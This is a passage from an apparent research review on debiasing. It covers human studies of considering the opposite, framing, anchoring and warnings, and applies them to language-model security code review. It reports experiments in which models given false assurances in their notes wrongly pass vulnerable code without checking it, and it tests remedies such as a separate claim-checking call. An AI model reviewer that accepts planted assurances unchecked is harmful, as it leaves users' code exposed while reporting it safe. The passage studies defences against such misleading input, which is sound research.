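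A more recent experiment, reported in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), found only small benefits. People rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered their average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75, and their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%. Ratings for service hardly changed. The paper reports the differences in cost rating and likelihood of reuse as significant, but neither would be significant in the usual two-sided test.

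### Framed choices

The disease problem changes how a choice is described rather than supplying a number as an anchor. *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008) tested a remedy for that kind of framing. The study gave 102 students three imaginary medical decisions and varied how the chances of each outcome were described. In one of two conditions, students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The other condition was a control. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three cases, while the students who made lists showed it in neither of those two.

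The result is encouraging but not conclusive. A framing effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when its size differs little between them, and a study of only 102 students could easily miss a weaker effect. The technique may also not work for everyone. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the framing effect in younger and older adults' medical decision making*, found no framing effect among younger adults in the debiasing condition. Without debiasing, older adults showed the effect in only one of the two formats Woodhead used to present probabilities, but with debiasing they showed it in both.

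Much larger numbers come from research on query theory, which holds that people decide by asking themselves about the options in turn. The reasons they think of first make later ones harder to recall, and a frame influences which questions come first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) combined experiments on this idea. Changing the order in which people considered their reasons reduced the framing effect from 0.92 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.09) to 0.39 (0.25 to 0.53), with about 1,700 people in each condition.

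These experiments are the best evidence that changing how people search for reasons can weaken framing effects, though more than two fifths of the effect remained. They changed the order of people's thoughts and didn't ask them to argue against a view they already held, so they support the mechanism more directly than they support the instruction to consider the opposite.

Some framing effects may have a simpler cause, which is that the options are described incompletely. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, studied 81 versions of framing problems with samples of 906 and 521 people. They note that the familiar pattern can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether an option's description includes only its good side, only its bad side, or both. For instance, "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who won't be.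 Listing advantages and disadvantages might help partly because it makes people fill in what the description left out. Filling in missing information wouldn't expose a false assurance, which a reviewer has to compare with the code.

### Alternatives other than the exact opposite

The alternative that people consider may not have to be the exact opposite. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) gave students case histories of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and asked about the relationship between taking risks and doing the job well. The histories supported no relationship, because each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test. Of the 307 students in the analysis, some first explained why risk-taking might go with success, and others why it might go with failure or why the two might be unrelated.

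People tend to find an outcome more likely after explaining it, and these students did too. On a scale from 1 (a strong negative relationship) to 13 (a strong positive one), the average rating was 10.12 among students who explained a positive relationship, 5.87 among those who explained a negative one, and 8.24 in a control group that explained nothing. Students who explained one relationship and then a different one gave averages between 8.24 and 8.93, close to the control group's, whichever two they explained.

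Hirt and Markman concluded that having to explain one alternative led students to think of others by themselves. The students' written reasons support this, since they often mentioned relationships that nobody had asked them to explain. Two other accounts don't fit the figures. If students had merely chosen a point midway between the two relationships they explained, those who explained a negative relationship and then no relationship should have averaged about 7, but they averaged 8.24. If a second explanation had only confused them, they should have been less confident or chosen the middle of the scale, and they did neither.

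The technique returned ratings to the control group's baseline here, but that baseline did not match what the case histories implied. The control group's ratings were already above 7, which meant no relationship, presumably because the students thought that firefighters need to take risks. Explaining a second possibility removed the influence of the first explanation but not this prior belief.

Hirt and Markman's second study challenges the account based on easily recalled evidence. They gave 548 students facts about two high school football teams, Norwood and Medway, and asked them to explain a win by one team in an upcoming game. Some then explained a win by the same team with a different margin. This second explanation shouldn't bring evidence for the other team to mind, and it didn't. Among students who explained only a convincing Medway win, 71% of the relevant facts they recalled favoured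 Medway, compared with 69% among those who explained both a convincing and a narrow Medway win, and 62% in the control group.

Yet their predictions became less extreme. On a combined scale where higher numbers favoured Medway, people who explained one convincing win averaged 0.40, and those who explained two kinds of win averaged 0.10. People's judgements can therefore improve while their recall stays one-sided. Perhaps the additional explanation makes them realise that the outcome is still open, rather than helping them collect contrary facts. That may be enough for a football prediction, but a security reviewer who became less certain without finding the missing check would gain much less.

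The alternative also has to be believable. In their third study, Hirt and Markman found that how plausible the alternative seemed influenced how well the technique worked. This would favour asking about a flaw the code could really have, such as a query that includes unfiltered user input, over asking the reviewer to imagine that something is wrong.

### When the search feels difficult

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that listing many contrary thoughts left people with more hindsight bias than listing a few. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In their first experiment, 56 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them learned who had won (the British in half of the versions, the Gurkhas in the other half) and then listed either two or ten ways the other side could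 have won.

Students who didn't know the result gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance of winning on average. Those who had listed two ways for the losing side to win gave that side 45%, which wasn't significantly different. Those who had tried to list ten gave it 24%. They thought of 6.7 on average, so they had more arguments for the losing side than the group that listed two, but rated it less likely to win.

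Sanna and colleagues explain this by the feeling of effort. Two thoughts come easily, which suggests that there were at least a few ways for events to go differently. Ten are hard to find, and people take the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many. In a second experiment, with 79 students, the typical difficulty rating was 6 out of 7 for ten thoughts and 3 for two. This time the students rated the chance of the outcome they had read about:

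| Condition | Average probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Outcome not known | 48% |
| Outcome known, no alternatives listed | 58% |
| Outcome known, two alternatives requested | 54% |
| Outcome known, ten alternatives requested | 68% |

The increase from 58% to 68% is significant but the decrease from 58% to 54% is not, so the experiments are better evidence that long lists do harm than that short lists help.

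Two follow-up papers make it less likely that people are reacting only to weaker arguments late in a long list, rather than to the effort of making the list. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), Sanna and Schwarz found that the backfire disappeared when people attributed the difficulty of listing items to their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Small had some participants contract their brow muscles, as people do when concentrating, while they considered other outcomes. These participants rated the known outcome as more likely than those who didn't frown.

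### What any judge would need

Some parts of this mechanism don't depend on human psychology. Any judge who gives too much weight to evidence that fits a claim could benefit from searching for evidence against it. The search can succeed only if contrary evidence is available and the judge can recognise it. The car experts could look at the Opel, whereas a reviewer who sees only a diff can't inspect a check that supposedly exists in another service. The judge must also let the evidence affect the verdict and be able to conclude that the search found nothing.

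An unsuccessful search is itself evidence. Suppose that 10% of changes are vulnerable, and that a careful search finds the flaw in 80% of those and never reports one in sound code. (These figures are invented.) If the search finds nothing, the probability that the change is vulnerable becomes

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%

So it can be reasonable to trust a change more after looking for problems and failing to find any. But the mistake in the ten-thoughts condition was to treat the difficulty of reaching an arbitrary number as good evidence about the war. Similarly, failing to find ten vulnerabilities in a small change is weak evidence that it has none, since even a dangerous change may contain only one.

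Other parts do depend on human experience. The backfire that Sanna and colleagues found requires a judge who feels effort and draws conclusions from it. A judge that never found the task difficult would avoid the backfire, but it would also lack a useful signal that it had run out of good reasons. If asked for ten flaws, it might list ten and make up most of them. The explanation by selective recall depends on recently used facts coming to mind more easily than others, and the politeness that Mussweiler and colleagues worried about requires a social relationship with the person who made the claim.

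## Considering the opposite and checking claims in language models

No published study appears to have tested whether telling an LLM code reviewer to consider the opposite makes it less swayed by misleading text. The available evidence comes from related experiments in which a model argues against a verdict on code, tries to refute its own guess in a puzzle, or checks someone else's claims about a function. Checking claims has the best support in security review, though it may not be the same remedy as considering the opposite.

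### Arguing against a verdict on code

Liu and Gao came closest in a small preliminary experiment. DeepSeek's chat model (deepseek-chat) audited 30 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, and judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs. With notes from a static analysis program, it judged 11 pairs correctly. Liu and Gao then had the model reconsider its verdicts in light of the concerns in those notes. It changed seven verdicts, and five of the changes wrongly flagged a patched function as vulnerable, which left nine correct pairs. Seven verdicts are too few to settle much, but the human studies give reason to expect this error, because listing reasons on only one side pushes a judgement towards that side.

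Presenting the concerns as a checklist worked less well, producing only 5 or 6 correct pairs. The model called more functions safe after working through the items, as though finishing the list were evidence that nothing else was wrong.

In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, using a system called VulTrial that builds in disagreement by imitating a courtroom. One agent acts as a security researcher and lists possible vulnerabilities. Another acts as the code's author and either rebuts each accusation or concedes it and proposes a fix. A moderator summarises both sides, and a review board gives a verdict on each accusation. The system flags a function only if the board finds at least one accusation valid, severe and in need of an immediate fix.

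They compared this with GPT-4o working alone, step by step, on the 435 function pairs in PrimeVul:

| Verdicts on a pair | GPT-4o alone | VulTrial with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 9.2% | 18.6% |
| Both flagged | 9.9% | 41.2% |
| Both passed | 74.3% | 28.7% |
| Both wrong | 6.7% | 11.5% |

Widyasari and colleagues emphasise the doubling in the top row, but adding up the rows shows that both the detection rate and the false positive rate rose, from 19% to 60% and from 17% to 53%. d′ is about 0.10 for GPT-4o alone and 0.18 for VulTrial, while c falls from 0.92 to −0.16, so the debate mostly lowered the threshold for flagging code. A reviewer that passes nearly everything rarely gives the two functions in a pair different verdicts, so moving its threshold towards the middle produces more correct pairs even if its ability to tell them apart stays the same. When the verdicts differed,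 GPT-4o was right about both functions in 58% of pairs and VulTrial in 62%.

The threshold seems to depend on how readily the author agent, which acts as the defender, concedes. Before fine-tuning, it conceded two accusations for every one it rebutted. After fine-tuning on 50 pairs, it rebutted four for every one it conceded, and the system's detection rate fell back to 21% and its false positive rate to 16%, about the same as GPT-4o alone.

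None of these tests included misleading text, so a debate might still protect a reviewer from it. The code smell study mentioned earlier did put false statements in the prompt. According to Liu and Gao's summary, models accepted them unless they were told to reason from the evidence first. That result is encouraging but may not apply to security review, because noticing a missing check is quite different from spotting an overlong function.

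### Trying to refute a guess

The clearest evidence that these techniques can help a language model comes from a number puzzle. In the psychologist Wason's 1960 experiment, people were told that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and tried to find the rule by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 gets a yes but learns little, because that triple fits both the guess and the real rule.

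Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, turned this into a game of up to 45 turns with a range of hidden rules. On each turn the model stated its current guess and proposed a triple to test. Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on, proposed about one triple that contradicted its guess for every seven that fitted it.

They then tried two instructions borrowed from research on people. "Think-in-Opposites" told the model to pick one property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" told it to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement, so that a triple that broke one rule was an example of the other.

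Jhaveri and colleagues report that the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In their detailed results, these averages match those of the six model configurations that reason at length before answering. In the five that don't, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from about 19% to 25%, and Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. The improvements were statistically significant only in the reasoning models. Most of the reasoning models also wrote more per turn when given the instructions, so extra reasoning may explain part of the gain.

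In a second puzzle, the models had to work out which objects switch on a machine. Think-in-Opposites again helped the reasoning models and had much smaller effects on the others. Qwen3-32B rose from 57% to 86% with reasoning turned on and fell from 64% to 56% with it turned off.

These results probably carry over only partly to code review. Think-in-Opposites specifies exactly what the model should try next, which is more than asking it to keep an open mind. The model also gets a truthful answer after every test in the game. A reviewer that can only read a diff gets no such answer, unlike the reviewers Shen and colleagues studied, which could run the code and write their own tests.

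### Restating the question in the opposite frame

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) applied the idea directly to framing in *DeFrame*, though in questions about social stereotypes. "Men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" express much the same stereotype, yet a model may reject one and accept the other. The researchers call the difference in measured bias between the positive and negative wordings the framing disparity. This disparity can be large even when a model has little bias on average.

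The method calls the model four times. The model first answers the question as written, then restates the question in the opposite frame. Next, it reads both versions and writes a short guideline for answering them fairly and consistently. Finally, it uses the guideline to revise its original answer.

On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the method reduced framing disparity by 92% and bias by 93%, averaged over eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Simpler prompts that told the model to treat groups equally, or to answer as an unbiased person would, also reduced average bias. But on two other benchmarks, they often left the gap between framings in place or widened it.

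The result is weaker evidence for considering the opposite because Lim and colleagues used only the BBQ questions that give too little information to answer. The correct choice is always "Unknown", so a model could score very well just by choosing "Unknown" more often. Similarly, a security reviewer tested only on vulnerable code could score well by flagging more code as vulnerable.

The researchers also added the steps one at a time, and most of the benefit came before they added the opposite frame. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.7% of the time with no intervention, 2.9% when it revised its answer, 2.4% when it also wrote a guideline, and 1.7% with the opposite frame added. The gap between framings fell from 3.1 points to 2.4, 1.9 and 1.7 over the same steps. The opposite frame did more on BBQ's questions about disability, where it cut the remaining disparity from 3.4 to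 0.2 on the benchmark's scale, but it made little difference on questions about gender. Lim and colleagues found that only the full method reduced disparity consistently.

The method also relies on both versions of the question having the same correct answer. "This input is checked" and "this input is unchecked" are opposites, so one of them is false, and making a reviewer respond consistently to both wouldn't help it find out which. Restating the claim might still be useful if it made the reviewer check the code again, and Liu and Gao's experiments with false alarms suggest that it could.

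### Anchors and contrary anchors

In an early study of numerical anchors, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to predict quantities such as temperatures and share prices, and gave them a high or low prediction attributed to someone else. On 12 such questions, they tried telling the models to reason step by step, state general principles first, reflect on the answer or ignore the prediction. None of these instructions reliably reduced the anchor's effect.

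Lou and Sun also showed GPT-4 both the high and the low prediction. On eight of the twelve questions, its answer came close to the one it gave without them. On the other four it didn't, and they noticed that the two predictions for those questions weren't on opposite sides of the unanchored answer.

In those four cases, GPT-4 seems to have averaged the answers it gave when shown each prediction alone. On one question, it answered about 235,000 with no prediction, about 523,000 with one and about 382,000 with the other. Given both, it answered about 454,000, almost exactly halfway between the two anchored answers. The other three failures were also near the midpoint. Averaging restores the original answer only if the two errors happen to cancel out. Adding a contrary claim to the description in code review would have the same weakness, and somebody would have to know which claim to add.

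Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built a larger test of 100 questions, which DeepSeek-R1 drafted and people selected and corrected. They counted a question as anchored if the anchor changed the model's answers significantly and by more than a set amount. Depending on the model, 22% to 61% of the questions met that definition.

They tried several remedies on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which were anchored on 34.7% and 40.0% of questions before any remedy. Giving the model a second turn to improve its answer raised those shares to 38.4% and 48.0%, and asking it to think carefully raised them to 36.8% and 43.0%. The best remedy had the model set out a standard for its answer before thinking again. It lowered Llama's share to 24.7% but not Qwen's, which was 40.8%. These shares are averages across types of anchor. The remedy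 helped both models when the anchor came as a "higher or lower" question, but no fewer questions were affected when the anchor was an irrelevant number.

The two reasoning models in that study were the least anchored, but they were also very large. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that the reasoning version of a model was never less biased than the non-reasoning version. In that paper, a simple instruction to restate the anchor before answering looked promising. It reduced anchoring on all five test items, but with so few items the result wasn't significant, and DeepSeek-V3 became more anchored.

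*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by asking for five weighted estimates instead of one across several kinds of bias. Only 11 of 45 preregistered tests confirmed the expected direction, and the only effect larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance was an increase in error. In later experiments on probability problems with known answers, working through the calculation brought models close to the correct result, while asking for more candidate answers and weights made them less accurate. Generating alternatives seems to help a model less than giving it a method for working out the answer.

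### True and false notes about the same code

Code reviewers can settle many questions from the code itself. Liu and Gao's main study relied on this to measure whether models check what they are told. It comprised 16,572 audits, using eleven model configurations and 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul in four separate sets.

The researchers wrote a program that lists the risky operations in a function, such as array accesses, memory copies and divisions. For each operation, it records which conditions hold on every path to it and what the function fails to guarantee. The researchers gave the models several versions of these records. Some were true, while others contained false assurances about a missing check in a vulnerable function or false alarms about an existing check in a patched one. A model could refute each false claim by reading the function.

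Most studies of framing compare misleading text with no text. Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, so the presence of notes, or the attention they draw to a line, can't explain the difference. The table shows the share of functions that each of the first four configurations judged correctly.

| Model | Vulnerable functions: true notes → false assurances | Patched functions: true notes → false alarms |
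|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances made deepseek-chat miss ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and catch only one that it had missed (p = 0.012). False alarms had the opposite of their intended effect. They led the model to clear eight patched functions that it had wrongly flagged with true notes, and to flag none that it had cleared (p = 0.008). Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 points compared with showing none, which could easily be chance.

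Accuracy is a poor way to compare models here, because a model that flags almost everything can hardly flag more in response to an alarm. So Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards what the note claims:

Δ(assurance) = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions

Δ(alarm) = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on patched functions

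A = Δ(assurance) − Δ(alarm)

The asymmetry, A, is zero if models follow both kinds of false note equally and positive if they follow assurances more. It averaged +0.13 in the first four configurations, but the researchers had devised the measure after seeing those results. They therefore wrote a prediction and an analysis plan before testing seven new models. In the new models, A averaged +0.16 (95% CI +0.10 to +0.24) and was positive in six. The exception, kimi-k2.6, flagged most functions regardless of the notes.

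A can be positive simply because a model already flags most patched functions, which leaves few more for it to flag after a false alarm. That limit can reduce an alarm's effect to zero but can't reverse it, so it doesn't explain why false alarms moved the seven new models away from "vulnerable" by 0.06 on average, while false assurances moved them 0.11 towards "safe". If alarms simply made models more suspicious, they would have produced more flags.

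### Why assurances go unchecked

The models' written answers suggest an explanation. When given an alarm, a model usually went to the line in question, found the check that the note said was missing, and dismissed the note as a false positive. When given an assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on to other parts of the function without looking for the check.

Liu and Gao measured this by counting answers that disputed a false note. Using a simple search for telltale phrases, they found that deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. That search misses some disputes. When two language models applied a hand-labelling guide to 80 answers from the DeepSeek models, the shares were roughly 70–81% for false alarms and 43–50% for false assurances. Qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and when it did, its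 verdict was right in 35 of 37 cases. False assurances hardly affected it in the first set of functions.

False assurances may just be harder to refute, since showing that a check is absent may require reading the whole function. To test this, the researchers gave deepseek-chat the notes in a separate call and asked it to compare every claim with the code. It had to mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quote the deciding line.

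| Claim in the notes | Share that deepseek-chat refuted |
|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| False alarm | 79% |
| True assurance | 2% |
| True concern | 45% |

The model could refute most false assurances when asked, about as often as it refuted false alarms, so it had failed mainly because it did not check them. The difficulty of refuting false assurances also played some part. Functions usually had several false claims, and the model refuted all of them in 36 of 57 functions with false assurances, compared with 48 of 57 with false alarms.

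This differs from the account of anchoring in humans, in which contrary facts are hard to recall. Deepseek-chat already had every line of the function in its prompt. In one experiment, Liu and Gao printed the cited line next to each claim, making the contradiction visible, but false assurances misled the model just as much. The model lacked a step that compared the claim with the line.

### Eight ways of presenting the notes

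Liu and Gao tried eight ways of getting deepseek-chat to make that comparison. The table shows how each changed detection of vulnerable functions that came with false assurances. They tested the top four in the table on one set of functions and the other four on another, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

| What changed | Change in detection under false assurances |
|---|---|
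| The model must quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points |
| Assurances become claims that the model should verify | +18 points |
| The notes leave out all assurances | no effect |
| The notes include the text of each cited line | no effect |
| A separate call checks the claims, and the notes leave out refuted ones | +6 points |
| A separate call checks the claims, and the notes list refuted ones as contradicted by the code | +13 points |
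| The model judges the function before it sees the notes | +5 points |
| The model judges first, then sees the checked notes and the list of refuted claims | +6 points |

Liu and Gao found that the best of four strategies was recasting assurances as claims to verify. It raised detection from 64% to 82%, with 16 functions newly detected and one no longer detected. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45% (p = 0.30). They concluded that they had overestimated the effect by choosing the strategy on the same functions they used to measure it.

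That is probably right, though the second test doesn't show that the instruction is useless. It included only 66 functions, and the model gained ten and lost five. A rough 95% confidence interval from those counts runs from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 19, and just includes the original estimate.

Having the model judge the function before it sees the notes is a sensible precaution against anchoring. It raised accuracy by 5 points when the model saw all the true notes (p = 0.023), but it gave little protection against false assurances. This is because an early verdict helps only if it is correct, and many vulnerable functions in this dataset are hard to recognise without help.

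After the failed replication, the researchers chose one strategy, the separate check with refuted claims shown, and fixed their hypotheses before testing it on 300 unseen pairs. Detection by deepseek-chat under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with 23 functions newly detected and six no longer detected (p = 0.002). For qwen-plus it rose from 78% to 84%, which wasn't significant (p = 0.13). This is the strongest result so far for any remedy of this kind in security review, but it comes from two models, both run without extended reasoning and given single functions.

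With true notes, the separate check left deepseek-chat's overall accuracy unchanged. That figure combines vulnerable and patched functions, so extra detections and extra false positives would cancel out, and the reviewer's threshold for flagging code could still have dropped. However, the checker refuted only 2% of true assurances, so it would seldom give the reviewer a new reason to flag sound code whose notes are accurate.

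The checker's more dangerous error is refuting true concerns. It did this to 45% of them, and each time the reviewer was told to disregard a real warning. When the notes were true, qwen-plus's detection of vulnerable functions fell by 5 points with the separate check. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but we would expect one if the checker dismisses concerns too readily.

### Whether checking is a form of considering the opposite

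Separate checking and considering the opposite both make a judge look for evidence against something it would otherwise have accepted, but they work quite differently in other respects.

When judges consider the opposite, they suppose that their own view is wrong. The checking call instead examines someone else's claim without assuming that it is right or wrong. It can confirm the claim, refute it or leave it open, and it must point to the line that decides the matter. A reviewer told to list reasons why a change might be vulnerable can always think of some, but it is much harder to invent an answer when asked whether line 40 tests the length of the input.

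Liu and Gao's method also differs from the human experiments by splitting the work between two calls. One looks for contrary evidence and the other gives the verdict. In the human experiments, one person forms a view, looks for contrary evidence and then revises the view. The strategy that failed to replicate, recasting assurances as claims to verify, was closer to the psychologists' technique because the same call had to question the claims and judge the function.

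With the separate check, the number of answers disputing a note rose from 56 to 114 out of 141, but the prompt had already identified which notes were wrong. The judging call may still be deferring to what it reads, trusting the checker's report as it had trusted the assurance. If so, the method makes deference safer but doesn't reduce it, and the verdict is only as reliable as the checker.

Some of the results fit this reading well. Each false assurance that Liu and Gao wrote replaced a true concern about the same operation, so the model lost a correct warning as well as gaining a false claim. Deleting the assurances didn't restore detection, and omitting only the refuted ones didn't help much. Listing those as refuted helped about twice as much as omitting them, though the study didn't test that difference directly. Refuting a claim that a check exists amounts to warning that the check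 is missing. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the reviewer a true warning, which these models already tend to investigate.

In that sense the method supplies the opposite of the misleading claim, but only after a checker has compared the claim with the code. Lou and Sun's contrary predictions had no such check, and they helped only when the errors happened to balance. The check also limits the method. Liu and Gao designed their false claims to be refutable from the function alone, yet the checker still left 14% of the false assurances undecided. A checker that sees only the diff should nearly always return "unclear" for claims about anything outside it.

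## Warnings and instructions to be fair in people

Warnings have a very uneven record, perhaps because, unlike considering the opposite, they give people no procedure to follow. Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) quotes a 1994 research survey by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke. In some studies, making people aware of a bias eliminated it. In others, people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

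### What it takes to correct a bias

Wilson and Brekke explained these results by what a successful correction requires. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) summarises the conditions: people must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to correct it. A warning mainly helps with awareness, and it can fail if any of the four conditions is not met.

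People have trouble noticing their own biases because they see the results of their thinking more clearly than the causes. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) describes an imaginary law partner, Ms Green, who interviews a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. She then wonders whether his race influenced her. She can't find out by examining her impression, because a biased impression of arrogance may feel just like an accurate one.

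Suppose a warning tells a human code reviewer that descriptions of code changes can mislead. The reviewer may accept this in general but see no sign of it in their own reading. They may notice the danger but do nothing, perhaps because they think security is another team's job. They may want to correct their verdict but not know how far the description has moved it. If they feel 80% sure that a change is safe, they can't tell whether they would have felt 75% or 40% sure without the description. Or the reviewer may know all of this and still not recognise a security flaw in the code when they look at it.

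Telling people to be fair mostly targets their motivation to be accurate, which may be why it reduced bias less than considering the opposite did in Lord and colleagues' experiments.

### Warnings about halos and anchors

For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) recorded two interviews with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. They then asked 118 students to evaluate him. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students could all hear the accent, much as a reviewer can read the code, but their overall impression of him still affected their ratings.

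Wetzel, Wilson and Kort (1981) found that forewarning people did not protect them from the halo effect. One possible reason is that an instructor's manner changes how the instructor's accent sounds, so a warned student hears an irritating accent and has no reason to blame the manner. Halo effects don't always appear, though. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* reports two studies in which people judged misconduct no more favourably when the student or researcher was attractive. The paper suggests growing awareness of bias as one possible explanation, but the studies didn't test this.

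In their 1996 experiments, Wilson and colleagues examined warnings about anchors in more detail. One experiment included 408 psychology students who knew little about how many doctors their town had. Most received an identification number of about 1,930, supposedly chosen at random, and judged whether it was larger or smaller than the number of doctors in the local phone book. They then estimated the number of doctors.

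Seven groups received a warning. The vaguest warning was only that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers. Other warnings included the direction of the effect or referred to the identification number itself, and one group read the false claim that large numbers lower people's estimates. Some students read the warning before they saw the number, others after making the comparison, and others after giving an estimate that they could then revise.

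| Condition | Average estimate of doctors |
|---|---|
| No number | 219 |
| Number, with no warning yet | 745 |
| Warning that large numbers raise estimates | 487 |
| The same, naming the identification number | 539 |
| The same, after students had copied the number down | 501 |
| False warning that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |

Every group that received the number gave significantly higher estimates than the group that didn't, whatever the warning. But the warnings had some effect. Students who could revise their estimates lowered them, and those who heard the true direction beforehand gave lower estimates than those who heard the false one. If unwarned students would have guessed about 745, the three true warnings in the table removed a little under half of the anchor's effect, though this figure is rough because individual answers varied a great deal.

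Many students apparently didn't notice that the number had affected them. On a scale where 5 meant "no effect" and 9 a large increase, they rated the effect at 5.23 on average for themselves and 5.53 for other people. The type of warning affected what students believed about others but not about themselves. Even the students who reported no effect guessed 365 doctors on average, well above 219. Noticing the effect might not have been enough to correct for it, since none of the warnings told students how large it was.

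*Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors* (Smith and Norris, 2019) also found no benefit from warnings when people started from a number they had come up with themselves. Its preregistered experiments failed to replicate an earlier positive result.

Knowing the subject seems to protect people better. In another of the 1996 experiments, 116 students estimated the number of countries in the United Nations (then 159). An anchor of 1,930 raised the estimates of students who said they knew little about the question, but not those of students who said they knew more. Presumably the second group could recall a rough answer and didn't need the anchor. A code reviewer who can settle a question by reading the code is in a similar position.

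### Correcting too much

A warning can make judgements worse if it prompts people to correct for a bias they have misjudged. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, questioned the common assumption that context pulls judgements towards it and correction pushes them away. In their flexible correction model, people rely on their own theory of how something has biased them and adjust their answer in the opposite direction. For example, a reviewer who has just read three dreadful changes might suspect that the next one looks better than it is, and judge it more harshly. People can misjudge the direction of a bias as well as its size.

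Suppose a false assurance lowers a reviewer's suspicion by *b*, and the reviewer, believing the effect to be *e*, raises it again by that amount. The remaining error is

*b* − *e*

If an assurance lowers a reviewer's suspicion by 10 points and the reviewer adds 25 to correct for it, they end up 15 points too suspicious. If the change is honest and its description had no effect on them, all 25 points are error.

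Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) showed how easily overcorrection can happen in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*. They had 83 students listen to tones, mark each as high or low, and write down the word that came before it. For half of the students, four of the words meant something like "friendly" or "helpful", while for the others, four meant something like "dishonourable". After an unrelated number task, the students heard about Thomas, a research assistant who gave exam questions to a friend in danger of failing, which was both helpful and dishonest.

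Before the story, half of the students answered questions that reminded them of the tone task, such as how many adjectives they had heard. The questions didn't mention bias. The students then rated how likeable Thomas was. The ratings are shown here so that 9 is the most likeable.

| | After "friendly" words | After "dishonourable" words |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 |

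Friendly words raised Thomas's likeability rating by 1.15 points without the reminder and lowered it by 1.35 points with it. Strack and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal, although it matched earlier findings about people who happened to remember such words. The reminder also reversed the effect on ratings of Thomas's friendliness and dishonesty. When students described him in their own words, the reminder removed the difference but didn't reverse it. No group heard only neutral words, so we can't tell how far each rating was from an unbiased one.

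The reminder raised the rating by 2 points after negative words but lowered it by only half a point after positive ones. One possible reason, which Strack and colleagues discuss from related research, is that people expect to like most others and so assume that negative information has influenced them more. If reviewers similarly expect most code to be sound, they might correct more for alarming descriptions than for reassuring ones. That would be the opposite of what helps catch vulnerabilities, but nobody appears to have tested it.

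Wilson and colleagues suggest that students corrected too much for the words but too little for the identification number because people hold different theories about the two. People can easily believe that thinking about dishonesty could affect their impression of someone, but not that an identification number could affect their guess about doctors. A pull request description is more like the words, because it concerns the code and a reviewer who learns that it may mislead can easily imagine having relied on it.

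Strack and colleagues say people can correct a judgement in two ways: they can *recompute* it from scratch without the suspect information, or *adjust* the answer they already have. Recomputing requires other, uncontaminated information, while adjusting requires only a guess about the bias. But adjusting leaves the underlying impression unchanged, so related judgements should still show the original influence.

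This distinction is useful in code review because the reviewer can still read the code. A reviewer who recomputes rereads it and judges it without relying on the description, while one who adjusts only moves the threshold and flags the change without having found a problem. The reviewer's comments might show which happened. Someone who flags a change but still wrongly describes its input checks as thorough has probably only adjusted.

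### Warnings that people could act on

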